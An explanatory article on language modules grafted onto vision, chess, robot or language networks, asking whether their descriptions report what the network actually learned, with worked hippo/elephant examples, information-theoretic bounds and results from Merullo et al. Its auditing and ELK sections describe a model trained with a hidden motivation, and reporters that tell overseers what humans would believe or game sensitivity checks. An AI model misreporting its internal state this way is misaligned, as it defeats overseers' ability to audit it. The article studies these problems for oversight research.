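# Can a language module attached to a neural network describe abilities the network does not have?

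## What is a grafted language module, and how could it say too much?

A grafted language module is a language model that engineers attach to a separately trained neural network to describe the network's internal states in words. The network might process photographs, chess positions or a robot's camera feed, and it cannot produce sentences itself. A vision network whose training never required it to distinguish hippopotamuses from elephants might represent both as something large, grey and four-legged. If engineers attach a language model whose training text contained both names thousands of times, and give the combined system a photograph of a hippo, the language model will probably name some animal, because descriptions of animal photographs usually do. If that name happens to be "hippopotamus", a reader will naturally but wrongly conclude that the vision network recognised a hippopotamus.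 How often real modules mislead people in this way, and how to detect it, are open questions.

The case is simplified. Real networks seldom lack a distinction completely; they make it well, badly or only under good conditions.

### The parts

The language module describes the perception network. For each input, the perception network computes a long list of numbers at each layer, called activations. The language module receives only these activations, not the photograph.

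It is harder to define what it means for a network to have a concept. A workable test is whether its activations for pictures of hippos resemble one another, and differ from those for pictures of elephants, even when the pose, lighting and background change. A network can fail this test while its activations still contain scattered details, such as the outline of an ear, that another system could use to identify the animal.

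A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. These pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. The model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Grafting is possible because the model will also accept lists of numbers that did not come from text.

### The simplest graft, step by step

*Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo, Castricato and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and very simple example. A single linear layer connects an image encoder (a perception network that turns a picture into activations) to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion adjustable numbers, or weights. Training changed only this layer. The encoder and GPT-J were both frozen, meaning that their weights stayed the same.

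1. The encoder processes a photograph. With BEIT, one of the encoders they tried, the result is 196 lists of 1,024 numbers each, about 200,000 numbers with no label on any of them.
2. The linear layer multiplies each list by a table of weights and so turns it into a list of 4,096 numbers, the length of GPT-J's word embeddings.
3. GPT-J takes in these 196 new lists as though they were the opening words of a text, although they match no actual words.
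4. GPT-J then predicts the photograph's caption, one token at a time. Training adjusts the linear layer so that the real caption becomes more probable.

In symbols, training looks for the linear layer P that makes this quantity as small as possible:

L(P) = − Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | Pv₁, …, Pvₖ, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here v₁ to vₖ are the encoder's lists, tᵢ is the i-th token of the caption, and p is the probability that GPT-J assigns to that token given those lists and the caption so far. For BEIT, the linear layer has about 4.2 million weights, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-J. Training ran for 15,000 steps of 2,048 picture-caption pairs each and took under two days on 16 graphics processors. Afterwards, the researchers gave the system a new photograph followed by the words "A picture of", and GPT-J continued the sentence.

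Their three encoders had been trained with different amounts of language. BEIT learned by predicting hidden patches of images, with no labels or text. An NF-ResNet learned to sort images into named categories, and CLIP learned to match images with captions. So only the BEIT graft involves a network trained without words, which matters for much of the evidence from vision. The researchers use the hippo and the elephant to illustrate their finding that all three encoders conveyed an animal's general properties about equally well, but BEIT conveyed much less about which animal it was.

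The captions determine what the module learns to produce. They came from Google's *Conceptual Captions*, a collection of about 3.3 million web images and their accompanying descriptions. An automatic pipeline filtered and tidied the text, leaving captions of about ten tokens on average. When a caption contains the word "elephant", it is usually because a person saw an elephant in the picture. Training then pushes the module to produce that person's word. The formula above has no term for whether the encoder's numbers distinguish elephants from anything else, and nobody checks this separately.

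Suppose the encoder produces identical activations for hippos and elephants, and that 70% of the training captions for such pictures contain "elephant" and 30% contain "hippo". The loss is then lowest when the module gives "elephant" a probability of 0.7 and "hippo" a probability of 0.3. If the system always picks the likeliest word, it will write "elephant" under every one of these pictures and be right seven times in ten. The caption then leaves out the uncertainty that the probabilities contain. Training does little to correct this, because hardly anyone captions a photograph "a hippo or possibly an elephant". A real graft that can adjust only a linear layer may not reach exactly these probabilities, but training still pushes it towards them.

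Researchers still build grafts this way. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) paired three newer language models with three vision encoders, froze both sides and trained only a small three-layer connector. One of the encoders, DINOv2, had learned without text. The training captions averaged 167 words, compared with about ten tokens in the older collection. Longer captions require the module to state far more detail, and the training treats all of it as something the activations should provide. Many widely used image-reading systems start from the same design but then train the language model further, so they are only partly comparable to a pure graft.

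### Verbalizers, chess engines and robots

Captioners attached to vision networks are one kind of module. A second kind, the verbalizer, is a language model that describes the activations of another language model, the target model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), from Anthropic, presents a verbalizer that starts as a copy of the target model. It receives a fixed written instruction with a gap, where the researchers insert the target's activation in place of a word's embedding.

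An untrained copy produces nonsense when given an activation, so the researchers first train it on summaries. Another Claude model summarises the text that the target model had been processing, and the verbalizer learns to produce that summary from the activation alone. The verbalizer's initial training descriptions therefore come from a model that read the input, much as web captions come from people looking at pictures. A later round of training rewards descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation. This ties the wording to the target's internal state, though how tightly is disputed.

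Modules of the third kind decode agents that play games or control machines. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, call a strong chess network a "silent expert" because it picks excellent moves without explaining them. They connected one such network to a language model with 3 billion weights and at first froze both, training only the connecting layers and a few new embeddings for squares and pieces. The training questions were about, for example, which pieces stood on a given file or could give check, and a program worked out the answers from the board. The researchers then trained the model on full explanations, starting with examples that GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI language model, wrote for 15,000 positions. The style of explanation therefore came from a system with no access to the chess network's activations. The resulting model plays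 at about grandmaster strength, which is good evidence that its moves are sound but weaker evidence that its explanations give the chess network's reasons for them.

*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a second chess system. Its training also began with only a connector between a frozen chess engine and a frozen language model, but the right answer at that stage was the engine's own preferred move, so the target came from the network itself. This made the vocabulary very narrow, since a move is a poor substitute for a description. The later training for commentary and other tasks had to use standards from outside the engine.

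*From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses a frozen world model, a network that predicts what will happen if a robot carries out a planned movement. A linear layer passes the predicted states to a Llama language model, which describes the outcome, such as a gripper taking a cup by its handle. The researchers trained the language model along with the linear layer, so this is a looser case of grafting.

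The difficulty about training targets predates all of these systems. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) wanted a driving network to come with explanations based on its internal state. They called such explanations introspective and contrasted them with "rationalizations", which merely justify the behaviour after the fact. For training data, they asked people to watch dashcam videos, imagine being a driving instructor, and write down what the driver did and why. They conceded that nobody could say "what the vehicle controller was thinking". They did tie the explainer's attention to the parts of the scene that the controller attended to, which limited what the explanations could mention. But they still measured success by agreement with the human observers.

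### Why anyone wants one

People can't read a network's activations directly, and most methods for analysing them produce more numbers or charts that only a specialist can interpret. A language module produces sentences instead, which take no special training to read. *Using an LLM to explain itself, and the limitations of such methods* (Africa, 2026) adds that users can ask the module follow-up questions. A module attached to a chess network could help teach people chess, and one attached to a car's driving network could, among other benefits, help passengers anticipate what the car will do.

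The main use with language models is auditing, the search for faults or hidden aims before a company releases a model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents verbalizers as a way to bring out what a model "knows but doesn't say". In one test, the company had trained a model to have a hidden motivation. An automated auditor with the verbalizer identified the motivation in 12 to 15% of attempts, without access to the training data used to implant it, while auditors with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time. The success rate is still low, but the improvement is large enough to explain why researchers use verbalizers even though, as Anthropic acknowledges, their explanations can be wrong.

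These uses raise the standard a description has to meet. Someone captioning a photograph for a website needs the right word and has no reason to care how the system arrived at it. An auditor, or an engineer deciding whether a vision network is safe to put in a car, uses the description as evidence about the network. If the network can only tell that a photograph shows a large grey animal, "large grey animal" is a better description for them than "hippopotamus", even when "hippopotamus" is a correct guess.

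### "This is a hippo" and "I can tell hippos from elephants"

A module can output claims about its input and claims about the network's abilities, and the two need different checks. "This is a hippo" is a claim about the input, which anyone can check against the photograph. "I can tell hippos from elephants" is a capability claim, a claim about how the network responds to a range of pictures. Checking it requires many photographs of both animals and a test of whether the network's activations separate them. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations.

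Whether a module describes a picture correctly does not prove what the network can do. The module may name the hippo correctly by guessing, even though the network cannot tell the two animals apart. It may also get the name wrong when the network can tell them apart, because the connecting layer failed to pass on the difference.

Claims about the network's abilities also have less evidence behind them. The module receives the activations the network computed for one photograph, which are weak evidence of how the network would treat the next thousand. The distinctions the encoder makes have probably shaped the linear layer, which was trained on some 30 million examples, counting repeats. But web captions describe pictures, not the eyesight of the person looking, so this training gives the module no practice in turning such information into a statement about ability. If a user asks whether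 it can tell the two animals apart, a "yes" most likely comes from ordinary text about what people and AI systems can do. Even the word "I" is unclear here, since it could mean the vision network, the language model or both together.

A related problem arises when language models describe themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the standard design for such systems, only because it learned to in training, not because it inspected its own workings. The paper therefore counts a self-description as introspective only if it is accurate and the model's internal state influenced it by an internal route, so that the model is not simply drawing conclusions from its own earlier output. A graft's claims about capabilities call for similar caution. A graft might say "I can tell hippos from elephants",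 and this might be true of the vision network, even if nothing in that network led the graft to say it.

### Confabulation

A claim of this sort is usually called confabulation, a term from the study of human patients. Much of the worry about language modules came from research on split-brain patients, people whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. According to the website Farnam Street, this research led the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga to propose an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere that builds explanations from whatever facts reach it.

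Gazzaniga describes confabulating as "giving a fictitious account of a past event, believing it to be true". This description fits a language module badly, because nobody knows whether a module believes anything, and because its invented answers can be true, as the lucky "hippopotamus" shows. A more useful definition is that a confabulation is a fluent claim, made without sign of doubt and without intent to deceive, whose content does not come from the process it supposedly describes.

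This is broader than some current usage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues name confabulation as a key limitation of their verbalizer, but their examples are verifiably false statements about the input text, such as a mention of a king who does not appear in it. Checking the text exposes these errors, but not true statements that the module would have produced whatever the network had computed, and it is little help with statements about the network's own processing. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that readers mistake verbal output trained to accompany a process for a report on that process because the wording is fluent and plausible. From the photograph and caption alone, nobody can tell whether "hippopotamus" came from the vision network or the language model.

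## Where can the module's words come from?

A graft might caption a photograph "a hippopotamus standing in a river in Africa". In this example, its vision network separates animals from cars and standing animals from lying ones, but lumps hippos together with other large grey animals. "Standing" can be a report, because it comes from a distinction the network itself has learned. "Hippopotamus" may be an extraction. The activations might still contain the outline of a small round ear, which the network never made part of any animal concept, and caption training might have taught the module to connect that outline with the word. "In Africa" is almost certainly filling in. The picture doesn't show which continent it was taken on, but text about hippos often mentions Africa, so the phrase comes from the module's prior, meaning what its own training makes likely before any activations arrive.

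Readers can't detect these differences from the wording, or from accuracy, since nearly all wild hippos do live in Africa. Extraction is the difficult case because an extracted "hippopotamus" is well supported as a claim about the photograph. It misleads only as a claim about what the vision network recognised, but an auditor would read it that way.

Verbalizers raise the same issue. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) imagine a verbalizer that receives a target model's activations for a text about someone called Alice and names her country. The target model may have retrieved the country, in which case the activations contain it. Or the verbalizer may have recovered the name "Alice" from the activations and supplied the country from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues call information privileged if it is accessible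 only by inspecting the model's internal states. This distinction differs somewhat from the one between report and extraction. Their definition excludes whatever an observer could get from the input, whereas a vision network's "grey" is about the input and still counts as a report, provided that the network learned to tell grey things from others.

### Three senses of "having" a concept

Whether a module has overstated a network's abilities depends on what it means for the network to "have a concept." People use the phrase in at least three senses: information about the concept can be recovered from the activations, a simple method can recover it, or the network uses it.

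The weakest standard is that the information is recoverable, meaning that some procedure, however elaborate, could work out from the activations whether the photograph shows a hippo. Language models meet this standard almost automatically. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different texts give a transformer different activations, so the activations determine the exact text. They ran billions of comparisons on six models without finding two texts with the same activations, and they wrote an algorithm that reconstructs the text. The proof needs some conditions. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) confirms that the language model GPT-2 meets them, and adds that the hard part is computing the text efficiently.

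The same proof shows why recoverability is a poor test of whether a model has learned something. The property already holds when a model has random weights, so by this test an untrained model would have learned every concept that anyone could apply to its input text.

That proof doesn't cover image encoders, where the evidence comes from experiments. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) trained a separate network on 115,000 pictures to rebuild photographs from the activations of frozen encoders, then tested it on other pictures. They point out that a standard CLIP encoder turns a picture into 150,528 numbers, exactly as many as the picture contains, so it need not discard anything for lack of room. How much survives depends on how the encoder was trained. SigLIP and SigLIP2 have the same design, but SigLIP2's training added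 captioning and the prediction of hidden patches, among other tasks, and its activations gave significantly better reconstructions. However, the rebuilding network also has a prior, because it has learned what photographs usually look like, and some of the detail in a rebuilt picture may come from that prior.

A readable concept is one that a simple readout, usually a linear probe, can find. A concept can be recoverable without being readable. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans by the ordinary mathematical measure, but they are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. The paper proposes a measure that counts only the information a specified, limited set of predictors can use. Under this measure, computation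 such as decryption can create usable information.

A vision network's layers do something similar. In *Super-Resolution in the Right Latent Space*, Lei, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined the 24 layers of DINOv3-L, an encoder trained on 1.7 billion unlabeled pictures. From the first layer to the last, a linear probe's accuracy at naming the object in a picture rose from 6.5% to 83.6%, while the quality of reconstructed pictures fell from 40.95 to 28.09 decibels (higher means closer to the original). The reconstruction figures are only illustrative, because the researchers fitted each decoder to a handful of images. But the pattern makes sense, because the early layers hold nearly the whole picture in a form that a simple probe can barely classify, and the later layers lose detail but make the categories easy to read.

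What counts as a "simple" probe is a matter of choice, and both low and high accuracy can mislead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that low accuracy may mean that the information is absent or only that the probe is too weak to find it. High accuracy means little unless the probe is tested on new pictures, because a linear probe on 1,024 activations can usually separate a thousand training pictures into any two groups, including random ones.

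The strictest standard requires the network to use the distinction in its own behaviour. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for when activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. To test for use, Harding proposes erasing the information about the property, leaving the activations otherwise unchanged as far as possible, and checking whether the system then does its task worse. Probes alone can't establish use, because activations may contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats probing's reliance on information rather than use as a general problem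 for the method.

Under the criterion about error, a network with a concept of hippos can misapply it, for example to a rhinoceros half under muddy water. A true report of the network's classification would repeat the mistake, so a module that outputs "rhinoceros" describes the photograph more accurately but the network less faithfully.

Language modules have the same limitation as probes. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, discuss decoders, trained tools that translate a system's internal state into a readable form. A graft fits this description. They argue that a decoder shows whether information is present, not whether it affects behaviour, because nothing flows back from the decoder into the system. Editing "hippopotamus" to "elephant" in a caption doesn't change what the vision network does. For a vision encoder, it is even unclear which behaviour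 would be relevant. An encoder such as BEIT was trained to predict hidden patches of pictures, but in a graft its activations go straight to the language module, so a researcher who wants to test whether the encoder uses the information has to return to the original training task.

The table applies the three senses to four imaginary vision networks.

| Activations for hippos and elephants | Recoverable? | Readable? | Used? |
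|---|---|---|---|
| The same for both animals | No | No | No |
| Different only in scattered clues, such as ear outlines | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Clearly separate, with no effect on the network's own task | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clearly separate, and the network's task depends on the difference | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose that a module attached to the network with scattered clues names hippos correctly 95 times in 100. If having the concept means that the information is recoverable, the module has described nothing the network lacks. If it means that the information is readable, the module has described a concept the network lacks, even though its captions are nearly always right. A module attached to the third network does this only if having the concept means that the network uses the information. People may therefore agree about every measurement and still disagree about whether a module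 describes abilities its network doesn't have.

Readability is the most natural place to separate report from extraction, because it depends on whether the network itself organised the information. The distinction is still blurred, since even a purely linear connecting layer feeds a language model with billions of weights, which can do further computation on whatever it receives. Extraction becomes even easier when engineers train the language model as well as the connecting layer.

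### A zebra made of parts

A network may also represent all the features of a concept that was absent from its training. Suppose a vision network was trained on horses and striped things but no zebras. Shown a zebra, it may produce activations for "horse-shaped" and "striped". The language module's training text often describes zebras as looking like striped horses, so the module can correctly output "zebra".

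The word "zebra" is not a lucky guess, because it depends on two distinctions that the network did learn, stripes and horse shape. A plain report would be "a striped, horse-shaped animal", and the module uses its knowledge of the world to get from that description to the name. "Zebra" is a well-supported claim about the photograph. The combined system can recognise zebras, but it is doubtful that the vision network can do so alone.

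A linear probe would not reveal the difference. Let h be 1 when the activations indicate a horse shape and 0 otherwise, and define s the same way for stripes. The sum h + s is greater than 1.5 only when both are present, and a linear probe works by adding up activations and comparing the total with a threshold. A probe trained on labelled zebra photographs could therefore identify zebras from the activations of a network trained without any zebras. By the standard of readability, that network has the concept, although its training did not produce it and its behaviour does not use it. So a successful probe shows that the activations separate zebras from other things, not that the network acquired the concept of a zebra.

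Composition can fail when the features come from different objects. A brown horse in front of a striped awning may activate both "horse-shaped" and "striped", and the module will mistake the horse for a zebra unless the activations also record that the stripes are on the awning. Some grafts pass on a separate list of numbers for each part of the picture, which may preserve the stripes' location, while a single summary of the whole picture may lose it. Composition also can't make distinctions that the features don't capture. "Horse-shaped" and "striped" do not distinguish a plains zebra from a Grevy's zebra, so a module that names the species must get that information from somewhere else. Similarly, "large", "grey" and "four-legged" narrow the options to a short list that includes hippos and elephants, but don't identify the animal.

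### The limit on what a description can convey

Information theory puts a ceiling on all of this. Let C be the concept in question, here whether the animal is a hippo or an elephant. Let Z be the activations that reach the module, Q the question someone puts to it, and D the description it produces. If D depends on the image only through Z and Q, then

I(C; D | Q) ≤ I(C; Z | Q)

I stands for mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, usually measured in bits. A yes-or-no question with equally likely answers has one bit of uncertainty. The bar means "given", so both sides count only information beyond what the question already reveals. The inequality means that a reader can't learn more about the animal from the description than the activations contain.

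The proof takes two lines. The information that activations and description together carry about the concept can be split up in either order:

I(C; Z, D | Q) = I(C; Z | Q) + I(C; D | Z, Q)

I(C; Z, D | Q) = I(C; D | Q) + I(C; Z | D, Q)

The last term of the first line is zero, because the description has no further connection with the animal once Z and Q are fixed. The last term of the second line can't be negative, so the inequality follows. It holds even when the module picks its words partly at random, as long as the random choice has no connection with the photograph.

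The condition fails if the module also receives the photograph's file name, the text of the surrounding web page or the output of another image encoder. The question can also reveal what is in the photograph. If a user asks "Is the hippo asleep?", the module can write about a hippo without using the activations. Conditioning on Q keeps such answers from counting as successes.

The ceiling also limits only what can be recovered from the activations. It applies to every way of processing them, so it can't be used to tell a report from an extraction. For language models, it may rule out very little. If the activations determine the exact text, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved, they contain all the information about C that the text does. The ceiling is then as high as it could be, and a verbalizer could in principle work out anything a reader of the text could.

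The inequality limits how much information a description conveys, but it doesn't limit how often the description is right. A module that always gives the same answer conveys no information, yet it can be right very often if that answer has a high base rate, meaning it is correct in a large proportion of cases.

### Hippos, elephants and the base rate

Take again the network whose activations are the same for hippos and elephants, this time with captions that say "elephant" for 80% of such pictures and "hippo" for 20%. Let q be the probability that the module gives to "elephant". Its average loss on that word is

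−0.8 log₂ q − 0.2 log₂(1 − q)

The loss is lowest, at about 0.72 bits, when q is 0.8, matching the captions. A module that gives the two words equal probability has a loss of 1 bit. One that gives "elephant" a probability of 1 has an infinite loss, because it gives the hippo captions a probability of 0.

A module that has learned this split and always outputs the more likely word is right 80% of the time. If it instead draws words at random according to their probabilities, it is right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. The expected results of drawing words at random for 100 photographs are as follows.

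| | Module outputs "elephant" | Module outputs "hippo" |
|---|---|---|
| 80 elephants | 64 | 16 |
| 20 hippos | 16 | 4 |

The module outputs "hippo" for 20 pictures, and 4 of them (20%) show a hippo. It outputs "elephant" for 80 pictures, and 16 of them (also 20%) show a hippo. Seeing either word should therefore not change a reader's belief about which animal is pictured. Both methods convey zero bits about that. They may still convey a lot about other things, since "elephant" rules out cars and teapots, which the activations do distinguish from these animals.

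Accuracy can also understate how much information a description conveys. Suppose a different network can distinguish hippos from elephants only weakly and unreliably, and its module outputs "hippo" for half of the hippos and a quarter of the elephants. The module is right only 70% of the time, so ranking by accuracy on these photographs would put it below a module that always outputs "elephant", which conveys no information. But a picture it labels "hippo" has a one-in-three chance of showing a hippo, compared with one in seven for a picture it labels "elephant". Its labels therefore convey about 0.03 bits of information per picture, which is very little but more than zero.

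### Why captions never reward "I cannot tell"

If the network can't separate the animals, an accurate output would be "a hippo or an elephant, I cannot tell which". Caption training discourages this output because captions almost never contain "I cannot tell". Suppose the module gives that phrase a probability of 0.1 and splits the remainder 80/20 between the animals. This raises the average loss by −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, compared with giving the phrase zero probability, which minimizes the loss.

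*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about models that ignore the image. The best such model has a higher loss than the best model that uses the image, and the gap equals the information the image carries about the answer once the question is known. When the question makes the answer easy to predict, the gap is small, so training only weakly favors the model that uses the image. The same argument applies to the activations in a graft. If they carry no information that distinguishes hippos from elephants, the gap for that choice is zero.

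Ahmed and colleagues also show that ordinary training doesn't constrain how a model responds to a blank or unrelated image, because the training data contain none. They then train models to decline in those cases. A missing concept is harder to handle. Blank images are easy to make and label, but nothing in the training data marks an ordinary photograph of a hippo as one that this particular network can't distinguish from a photograph of an elephant.

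Scoring complete answers as right or wrong doesn't help either. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) studied factual questions, such as someone's birthday, but their argument also applies to captions. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, guessing never scores worse on average than declining to answer, however unsure the model is.

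A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If each mistake loses k points, answering "elephant" earns 0.8 − 0.2k on average. With a penalty of 3, the guess still earns 0.2 points. With a penalty of 4 it earns nothing, the same as declining, and with a penalty of 9 it loses a point on average. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A model should answer only if its confidence exceeds t, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, which is 4 for a threshold of 80%. The scheme relies on the model's probabilities being accurate. According to Kalai and colleagues, they often are after the initial training on text. Later reinforcement learning may make them less accurate.

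Even a well-designed penalty discourages uncertain answers, whereas an auditor needs it to discourage answers that the network didn't supply. If 99% of the captions said "elephant", a module attached to the same blind network would do best to answer "elephant" until the penalty reached 99 points. It would answer every time and nearly always be right, even though the network can't make the distinction.

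### A reporter attached to a predictor

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe an earlier version of the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, uses camera footage and a planned series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. Some plans might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera, so that the predicted video looks fine. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somehow. The researchers therefore attach a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People supply the training answers for cases simple enough for them to judge.

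Training might produce either of two reporters, a direct translator or a human simulator. A direct translator converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. This can involve composition, as with the zebra. If the predictor represents only what is at each point in space, the translator has to check which points lie inside the vault. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video. The two give the same answers, and so have the same loss, in cases that people judge correctly. They differ when tampering is too subtle for a person to notice, which is when the answer matters most. If the training data includes human mistakes, the human simulator fits it better because it reproduces them.

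Much of this carries over to grafts. Captions also come from people looking at pictures, so a module that outputs what a person would write fits its training data perfectly, whatever the network has learned. The module can do this by extraction if the activations preserve enough of the picture; otherwise it has to fill in the missing details.

As a remedy, Christiano and colleagues consider penalising complicated reporters, since a human simulator needs a whole model of how people understand the world while a translator needs only something like a dictionary. They conclude that this fails if the predictor is complicated enough, because the dictionary then becomes larger than the human model. The remedy may work even less well for a graft, because the language model's weights already contain much of the human model, and a penalty on the complexity of the connecting layer would hardly affect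 it.

Another proposal was to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to changes in the predictor's state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe how a reporter could defeat this by using the state as a "random seed", an arbitrary way to choose among answers a person would find plausible. In the hippo case, suppose that the activations vary with the brightness of the sky, which has no connection with the animal, and that the module outputs "hippo" whenever the sky is in the brightest fifth. Its words then change with the activations but still convey zero bits about the animal. Showing that a description responds to the network therefore doesn't show that it reports what the network has learned.

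The analogy fails when the network lacks the relevant knowledge. Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as a failure only if the model knows better, and their informal criteria for knowing resemble the standard of use. Among other things, some feature of the model's computation must track the fact in question, and that tracking must be part of why the model performs well. A vision network that never separated hippos from elephants has no better answer for the module to report. The danger in the vault is that the reporter leaves out something the predictor knows, whereas a grafted module might add something the network doesn't know.

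In the vault, true answers for cases that fool human observers would favour the translator, although Christiano and colleagues doubt that they would be enough in the worst case. In a graft, the labels are mostly true already, but they are still the wrong training target for anyone who wants to know what the network has learned. More careful captions would not fix this, because researchers would need captions that mention only what the network can distinguish. To write those, they would first have to use probes or other tests to find out what it can distinguish, which is what they wanted to learn from the module.

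## What does a module say about distinctions its vision network never learned?

The experiment closest to this question is still the one from 2022 by Merullo and colleagues, who attached GPT-J to encoders trained with different amounts of language. They used BEIT (trained on pictures only), NF-ResNet (pictures with category labels) and CLIP (pictures with captions), with untrained, randomly weighted encoders as controls. They also tried a second version of BEIT that was further trained to sort pictures into labelled categories. GPT-J and all the encoders stayed frozen.

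| Encoder | Caption score | Questions answered correctly | Animals named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| NF-ResNet, random weights | 4.8 | 37.4% | 0.4% |
| BEIT | 22.3 | 31.7% | 13% |
| NF-ResNet | 36.2 | 39.2% | 43% |
| CLIP | 54.9 | 40.3% | 59% |
| BEIT with label training | 51.0 | – | – |

The caption score, CIDEr-D, measures how well a caption's words match what people wrote about the same photograph, giving more weight to informative words. The photographs came from COCO, a standard collection. GPT-J received four solved examples before each question.

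Captions improved with the amount of language in the encoder's training. But BEIT, which was trained without language, still scored more than four times as high as the random network, so an encoder like this can still pass a good deal of information through one linear layer. BEIT's question answering looks much worse, since its 31.7% is below the 37.0% that GPT-J reached without a picture. But on questions beginning "what animal is", GPT-J scored 16.8% with BEIT, compared with 10.2% without a picture, 28.6% with NF-ResNet and 63.6% with CLIP.

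### Hippos, elephants and 48 other animals

For the animal test, Merullo and colleagues generated captions for about 37,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. They counted a caption as correct if it contained the animal's name. There were large differences in the results between animals, which the averages in the table above do not show.

| Animal | BEIT | NF-ResNet | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippopotamus | 6% | 59% | 92% |
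| Rhinoceros | 4% | 30% | 98% |
| Elephant | 37% | 96% | 99% |
| Giant panda | 0% | 76% | 90% |
| Zebra | 77% | 100% | 100% |

The BEIT graft almost never named a hippo. It missed most of the elephants too, so it wasn't simply writing "elephant" under every large grey animal. The zebra result shows how uneven BEIT's knowledge is, and stripes may well explain that result. All of these figures somewhat understate performance because captions were scored one word at a time, which is probably why polar bears, blue whales and four other animals with two-word names scored zero with every encoder.

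The graft's mistakes matter more here. Merullo and colleagues measured how close each wrong name was to the right one in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a tree from general to specific. On a scale where 1 means the same word, BEIT's mistakes averaged 0.80, about the same as NF-ResNet's 0.81 and CLIP's 0.79. The researchers concluded that BEIT conveys roughly what sort of animal is in the picture, even when the name is wrong.

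This measure is weaker evidence than it looks, because an animal picked at random from the list scores 0.76. All 50 animals are mammals and are close together in the tree. For hippos, BEIT's wrong names averaged 0.76 and a random pick 0.79. Mistakes are also hard to compare across encoders, because CLIP's come only from the photographs that were difficult for it, while BEIT's come from nearly all of them.

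Comparing the animals' properties gives better support. The photographs come with a list of 85 properties, such as "claws", "stripes" and "jungle", marked as true or false for each animal. Merullo and colleagues measured how closely the properties of the animals named in the captions matched those of the real animal. BEIT averaged 0.89 out of 1, against 0.71 for random picks and 0.74 for the random network. For hippos the gap was wider, 0.80 against 0.47 for random picks. So BEIT's wrong names were not arbitrary, although NF-ResNet (0.96) and CLIP (0.98) scored higher.

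Even this method gives the graft too much credit, because it scores the properties of the animal named in the caption, whether or not the caption mentions them. Suppose BEIT's activations convey only that a walrus is a bulky animal in water, and GPT-J writes "seal". The graft then gets credit for every property that seals and walruses share, including those no photograph could show. Some of its apparent knowledge of properties therefore comes from GPT-J's knowledge of seals.

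### The beach and the sandcastle

Merullo and colleagues had noticed a related problem, which they call "LM runoff" (LM means language model). If GPT-J receives enough information to write "the beach", it may continue with "building a sandcastle", because those words often appear together in text. A reader then assumes that the encoder picked up both. In the terms used so far, "beach" is a report and "sandcastle" is filling in, but GPT-J states both in the same sentence with the same confidence.

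They considered the problem "very limited" in scope, though they conceded that nobody can know exactly how much of a caption the encoder supplied. As a partial control, they ran GPT-J on the questions without any picture. But in runoff, the language model adds to something the encoder did convey, as when a real beach leads it to mention an imaginary sandcastle. Without a picture, the model has no beach to start from, so this control can't show how often that happens. Measuring it would take photographs of beaches with and without sandcastles, and a count of how often the word "sandcastle" appears in the captions for each group.

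The sample answers show how little GPT-J needs to produce fluent text. Given a photograph of a fallen skier and asked what activity had caused the fall, the graft on the random network answered, "He was a member of the wrestling team." The BEIT graft was asked how many minutes a girl had needed to get her kite into the air, which no photograph could show, and it answered about five.

### Did BEIT lack the categories?

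GPT-J names animals poorly when it captions images from BEIT's output. BEIT may never have learned to separate hippos from rhinos, or it may separate them in a form that one linear layer can't pass on to GPT-J, and the captions would be the same either way.

The version of BEIT trained with labels has the same design as the version without them and learned from the same collection of pictures, but its caption score was more than twice as high. So BEIT's design doesn't prevent a linear layer from passing category information to the language module. It's still unclear whether BEIT distinguished those categories before label training, which could have created the distinctions or only made existing ones easier to read.

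Merullo and colleagues therefore trained linear probes on the encoders' activations. On COCO's 80 object categories, BEIT did worse than NF-ResNet and CLIP but far better than the random network. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 categories, BEIT beat NF-ResNet by 0.57 to 0.47, where 1 is a perfect score. The researchers suspect that BEIT handles very blurry pictures better.

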